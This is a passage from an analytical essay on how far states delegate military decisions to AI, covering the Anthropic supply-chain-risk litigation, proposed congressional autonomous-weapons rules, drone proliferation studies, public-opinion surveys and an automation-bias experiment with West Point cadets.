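Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. The court stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

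The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it refuses to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

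Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, her colleagues had given more weight to the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". That objection would apply to any large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

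On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in place.

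The case concerned how far the government can go against a supplier that limits how its AI is used, so neither court had to decide whether the military may let AI choose targets. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy a model from a company with no such limits.

### What Congress and the contracts changed

Congress could restrict the military directly. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

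- The directive's requirement of human judgment and its review process would become law.
- Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets.
- The Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

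The Republican majority accepted a text that came largely from Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision on human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the bill's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The bill would give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon was asking to cut by two-thirds.

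By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate committee's rules were therefore still proposals more than seven months after the designation.

The executive branch acted faster. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Trump then told agencies in a June memorandum to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. But the government did not want to lose Anthropic's technology altogether. In April, the company offered agencies its new model, Mythos, for cyber defence, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

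### AI in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The military still had access to Claude because of the six-month phase-out. In the following days, news outlets reported that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, was using Claude through the Maven Smart System to help identify and rank targets. Horowitz described Maven to Schneider as a dashboard that combines intelligence for senior commanders and can recommend increasingly specific courses of action. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sort data and said that people made the final decisions.

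This shows that AI supported American targeting, according to Cooper only as decision support, but not how many targets the software suggested or how carefully officers checked them. Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about 42 an hour, but its officers could have prepared many of those long before the war. As with Israel's campaign in Gaza, the share of suggested targets that officers rejected would be better evidence than the pace of strikes.

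Horowitz worries more about AI that advises senior leaders than about autonomous weapons. Soldiers who operate a weapon have training, procedures and a strong personal interest in its reliability, while a senior leader whose dashboard recommends a plan may have none of these. Directive 3000.09 does little about this danger because it covers weapons, and neither of Anthropic's two limits clearly ruled out using AI to help a commander choose targets.

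### Expert companies as a second set of agents

AI companies, like military officers, are agents the government has to control. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a state cannot fully control private experts while also getting the most from them. Strict rules reduce the benefits of the experts' independent knowledge, but companies left alone may neglect military needs or let their technology spread to rivals.

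They expect the state's approach to depend on how fast technology is changing and how intense competition between major powers is:

| Technological change | Competition between powers | Expected approach |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies build capacity together |
| Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own expertise |
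| Strong | Strong | Binding rules, close monitoring and penalties |

Johansen and Kruck find that American policy on autonomous weapons has moved through all four approaches in recent decades because each leaves policymakers dissatisfied. The designation, which came four months after their article, fits the last row well, since the Pentagon imposed a binding clause and penalized a company that refused it. The drawback they predict also appeared when the Pentagon gave up a model whose abilities its secretary had praised.

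Their theory does not explain why the punishment was so severe. Ending the contract would have restored the Pentagon's control over its own systems. Barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, added little to that control but gave other suppliers a strong reason to comply. The government's lawyers attributed the designation to distrust, while the California court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

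The Pentagon's fear also resembles that of a ruler who replaces disloyal soldiers with machines and then has to trust the engineers. Michael described the danger as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Democracies evidently can have this worry too, but Anthropic could answer it in open court and win part of its case, which would be much harder for a company in China or Russia.

### Which restraints had force

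| Restraint | What it did | Effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Law and Pentagon policy | Required a responsible commander and senior review of most new autonomous weapons | Real, but allows a great deal of delegation |
| Congress | Drafted binding rules in a Senate committee | None by mid-October 2026 |
| Courts | Struck down one designation and upheld the other | None directly |
| Companies | Anthropic refused two uses | Kept one company's model from being licensed for them |
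| Officers | Take part in weapons reviews | Hard to judge from public evidence |

Of these restraints, only Anthropic's refusal both targeted a particular use of AI and went beyond existing law and policy, and the Pentagon could get around it by switching suppliers. The refusal would have constrained the Pentagon more if the other leading companies had insisted on the same limits, but the appeals ruling makes it less likely that they will. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

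Officers may have limited how much they delegated to AI in ways outsiders cannot see, for example by rejecting an unreliable weapon during a review. Some retired senior officers and former service secretaries supported Anthropic in court, but they no longer command anyone.

These events give limited support to the idea that democratic institutions hold back military AI. They exposed the Pentagon's demands and produced detailed proposals for tighter rules, but they had not yet taken any decision away from a machine. The United States was a democracy both when it adopted the 2023 safeguards and when it demanded unrestricted lawful use three years later, so something else must explain the change. The most obvious explanation is the new administration, but the models also became much more useful to the military over those years, which would have made a supplier's limits harder to accept under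 any president.

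## Counts of drone owners and surveys of opinion

The American record covers one country through changes of government. Studies of many countries can compare states that differ in regime type but face similar threats or have similar wealth. The main studies of this kind count which states own drones or survey people on which military uses of AI they would accept, but neither method measures delegation of military decisions to AI.

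### Who acquired drones

Sauer and Schörnig, who explained drones' appeal to democracies by cost, casualties and law, began by counting the countries that had medium or heavy drones. The 2011 edition of *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces, listed 34. Of these, 24 (71 per cent) were democracies, defined as countries with a Polity score of 6 or more.

That share means little without a baseline. Polity rated more than half of the world's states as democracies at the time, and most wealthy states were democracies, so the list would probably have leaned towards democracies even if regime type had no effect. Nearly all of these drones were unarmed. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020).

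In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. They found that countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek drones, and that technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones.

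Comparing democracies with all other states can hide a pattern like this. If 10 per cent of democracies, 10 per cent of full autocracies and 4 per cent of mixed regimes had armed drone programmes, and there were as many full autocracies as mixed regimes, democracies would lead the rest by 10 per cent to 7, even though full autocracies were just as likely to have a programme. The finding is consistent with democracies and full autocracies wanting the same weapon for different reasons, but it doesn't show what those reasons are.

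*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examined which states pursued and which obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, separating the years before and after China began exporting them. Regime type had no significant effect through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and to obtain them. States seeking higher international status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, so some governments may have wanted them partly for prestige.

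The result for the earlier period is weak evidence that regime type made no difference. Only three countries owned armed drones by then, and all three were democracies. If half of all states were democracies and regime type had no effect, three owners picked at random would all be democracies one time in eight. The study also counted states that tried to get drones, which gave it more cases, but an effect would still have had to be large to show up.

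### How supply can look like preference

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change after 2010 to China's entry into the export market. Their article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* reports that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, and nine of those were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France.

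The difference came partly from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement meant to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It restricts exports of systems that can fly more than 300 kilometres and carry more than 500 kilograms, and it treated large drones like missiles. China is not a member and says its export models fall just below these limits. Washington also imposed more conditions on buyers than China did, requiring them to obey international law and not to use drones for unlawful force or surveillance against their own people.

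Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates asked the United States for armed drones. Washington refused, and they bought Chinese ones. A count of owners would have missed that these countries wanted armed drones before they bought them.

The share of states that own a weapon depends on how many want it and how many of those can get it. Suppose 40 per cent of democracies and 40 per cent of autocracies want armed drones, but one in five of those democracies can find a willing seller at a price they can afford, compared with three in five of those autocracies. Then 8 per cent of democracies and 24 per cent of autocracies will own drones. Judged by ownership, autocracies would look three times as keen, although both groups wanted drones equally. Counting the states that pursue drones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a government may not bother to seek a weapon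 that nobody will sell it.

According to the article, non-democracies were over eight times as likely as democracies to get armed drones from 2011 to 2019. This figure is probably an estimate from a statistical model, since at least three of the 18 new owners (France and two of China's customers) were democracies. With so few cases, a handful of different sales could have changed the figure considerably.

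The market has changed a great deal since then. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 agreement to make slower drones easier to export. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American defence think tank CNAS, records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 and the United States 8. If Chinese supply caused the gap between regimes, Turkey's rise should have changed it, perhaps by giving democracies another seller. The data in *Who's prone to drone?* end too early to test this. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite figures of 40 states using drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, so a new study would have many more cases.

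### Owning a drone and delegating a decision

Scharre and Horowitz pointed out in 2015 that a person controlled any use of weapons on the remotely piloted drones of the time. Even a perfect count of armed drones would therefore be little evidence of delegation.

The United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from China and reportedly also bought a South Korean sentry gun. The gun's manufacturer says all of its users chose to have a person approve each shot. The country would rank high on a list of drone owners, but it may have delegated very little to either weapon. A navy with no armed drones, on the other hand, may have a gun on its ships that fires by itself.

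The counts of drone owners are more relevant to the earlier argument that a ruler might prefer a few loyal operators at consoles to many pilots who could turn on him. Non-democracies did acquire more armed drones after 2010, as that argument predicts. But the timing follows Chinese exports, and nobody has shown that the rulers who most feared their officers bought first.

### What people in nine countries accept

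Democratic restraint on military AI presumably depends on voters who object to it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"):

1. Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes.
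2. Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat.
3. Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.
4. Identifying possible targets for future air strikes.
5. Suggesting ways to attack during combat.
6. Detecting and destroying enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

The first three uses are non-lethal and the last three are lethal. Within each group, the AI decides more as the list goes on. In all nine countries, the sixth use received the lowest average rating, and non-lethal uses as a group rated higher than lethal ones.

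| Country | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Destroying units without human intervention | Drop from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 0.34 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 0.52 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 0.43 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 0.54 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 0.97 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 0.91 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 0.82 |
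| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 1.18 |
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 1.19 |

Britain was the only place where the average for fully autonomous lethal force fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Across all six uses, China had the highest average at 5.39, followed by Taiwan at 5.30, while Britain had the lowest at 4.61. For fully autonomous force, the average was 0.08 higher in Taiwan than in China, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Taiwan is a democracy and China is an autocracy, but they face the same possible war, so their similar scores are evidence against a strong effect of regime type on opinion.

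The averages are only roughly comparable across countries. People in different countries may hold the same opinion but use a seven-point scale differently, and the survey's statistical checks could not rule this out. Chinese respondents, for example, rated the appropriateness of fully autonomous force at an average of 4.98 out of 7, but they also gave an average of 5.49 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. These answers are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may tend to agree with any statement, and others may not want to criticize their armed forces in a survey.

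The drop in each country's rating for autonomous killing is a better guide, because a habit of choosing high numbers raises both ratings. China's drop is similar to Italy's, while the drops in Taiwan and Spain are smaller than China's. Britain and Germany have the largest drops.

Missing answers also distort the comparison. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who gave no rating tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy and to see fewer benefits in AI. The French average therefore probably overstates support more than the Chinese one does.

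Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI. The best predictor was how strongly a person believed that AI benefits society, measured on a seven-point scale. Each additional point on that scale went with 0.45 more points of support. Chinese respondents rated AI's benefits 0.87 points higher than British respondents did, which by this estimate would account for about 0.39 of the 0.78-point gap in average support between the two countries. The survey can't show that optimism about AI causes support for military AI, but such optimism could explain about half the gap without regime type playing a direct role.

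Earlier polls found more opposition. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cites a 2018 Ipsos poll in 28 countries where 61 per cent opposed fully autonomous weapons. Opinion may have softened since then, but the questions also differed. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defence system" that attacks enemy units on the battlefield, and they expect an offensive weapon would have drawn more opposition.

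China was the only non-democracy in the survey, so the results cannot separate any effect of autocracy from everything else that distinguishes China. The survey also left out Russia, Ukraine and Israel. Even with more autocracies, it would measure what people accept, not what governments do. Two publics with identical opinions could have very different influence if only one can vote its leaders out. The American public's reservations about autonomous killing had not led to a law against it by late 2026.

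### Cadets and machine advice

An experiment with military cadets comes closer to measuring actual behaviour. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

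Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The person could then keep or change their own answer.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 per cent of the time. These rates are shares of all such rounds, including those where the advice was right. For only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. Cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public by either measure.

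The researchers counted rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rates were similar, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. An AI gave the advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would produce about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the reported rate covers 516. The researchers also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

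Cadets paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being developed. The public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds, respectively. The cadets' results are encouraging for armies that want officers to trust software only as much as its testing justifies.

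Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so could several other differences. The cadets were nearly all American and mostly men, volunteered for a little course credit, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They also knew more about AI, and in the original nine-country study, people with the strongest background in AI relied on it least, while those with a middling background relied on it most.

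The experiment can't show whether regime type or command style affects trust in machines, because it tested cadets from only one army. The 2022 study included city dwellers in China and Russia, but its main analysis adjusted for differences between countries instead of comparing democracies with autocracies. Giving the same test to officers from several armies would be more useful, especially if some had trained under mission command and others under centralized command. It would still not show how officers behave under orders, because an officer who would question the software on her own may follow it if headquarters tells her to.

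### A dataset that measures delegation

To test the effects of regime type and command style directly, researchers would need a dataset that records how much each state delegates, by system and year. Existing collections cover parts of this. SIPRI recorded the autonomous functions of military systems and mapped which countries had automatic air defences and tank protection. The political scientist Heather Roff coded weapons in service from Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany for about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, target identification and firing (Future of Life Institute, *AI Researcher Heather Roff*). Her collection held 256 systems by January 2017 (Roff and Moyes 2017, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*).

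Both focused on what weapons can do, but the rules for using a weapon can change without any change to the weapon itself. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) also found no up-to-date review of autonomous weapons that covered land, sea and air together. The table shows how a better dataset might code four air defence and sentry gun cases by degree of delegation, from informing a person (1) to acting alone (4).

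| State, system and date | Deepest degree available | Degree permitted | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Patriot, 1984 | 3 | 2 | Army |
| United States, Patriot, 1991 | 3 | 3, against ballistic missiles | Army |
| United States, Patriot, after the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 | 3 | 2 | Air force |
| United Arab Emirates, Super aEgis II, by 2017 | At least 3 | 2, according to the manufacturer | Buyer; level of command unknown |

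The first three rows would look identical in a list of Patriot owners. The dataset should also record the task, what crews did, who could switch the automatic mode on, and how reliable the evidence is. Coding each function separately would avoid having to decide whether a whole weapon is "autonomous". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that no accepted benchmark exists for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

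With these records, researchers could estimate an equation such as:

*D = system + year + βR + γC + δX + error*

*D* is the degree of delegation a state permits, *R* is its regime score, and *C* is how centralized the unit's command is. *X* stands for the rival explanations, including threat, warning time and wealth. The "system" term removes what all owners of the same weapon share, so the estimate compares, say, German and Saudi rules for Patriot instead of comparing Patriot with a sentry gun. A precise estimate of *β* near zero would mean that regime type makes little difference when the other factors are equal. Separate measures of elections, legislative constraints and the ruler's fear of a coup would be better than the overall regime score.

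Secrecy would be the biggest problem. Suppose democracies and autocracies both let 40 per cent of their systems fire automatically, but outsiders learn about eight in ten of the democratic cases and three in ten of the autocratic ones. If researchers coded unreported cases as "no", they would record 32 per cent for democracies and 12 per cent for autocracies. They need a separate code for "unknown" and a way to estimate how much each government hides. Counting news reports about autonomous weapons, which Kosmyna suggests as one measure, would be biased in the same way because some countries have a much freer press.

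It would also be hard to separate *β* from *γ* in the equation, because no clear present-day case combines autocracy with mission command. Comparisons within one army would help isolate the effect of command style. For regime type, the Patriot missile system would be a good place to start, since its operators include democracies such as Germany, Japan and Spain and autocracies such as Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But if their crews learned to use it from American instructors, their rules may be similar for reasons unrelated to regime type.
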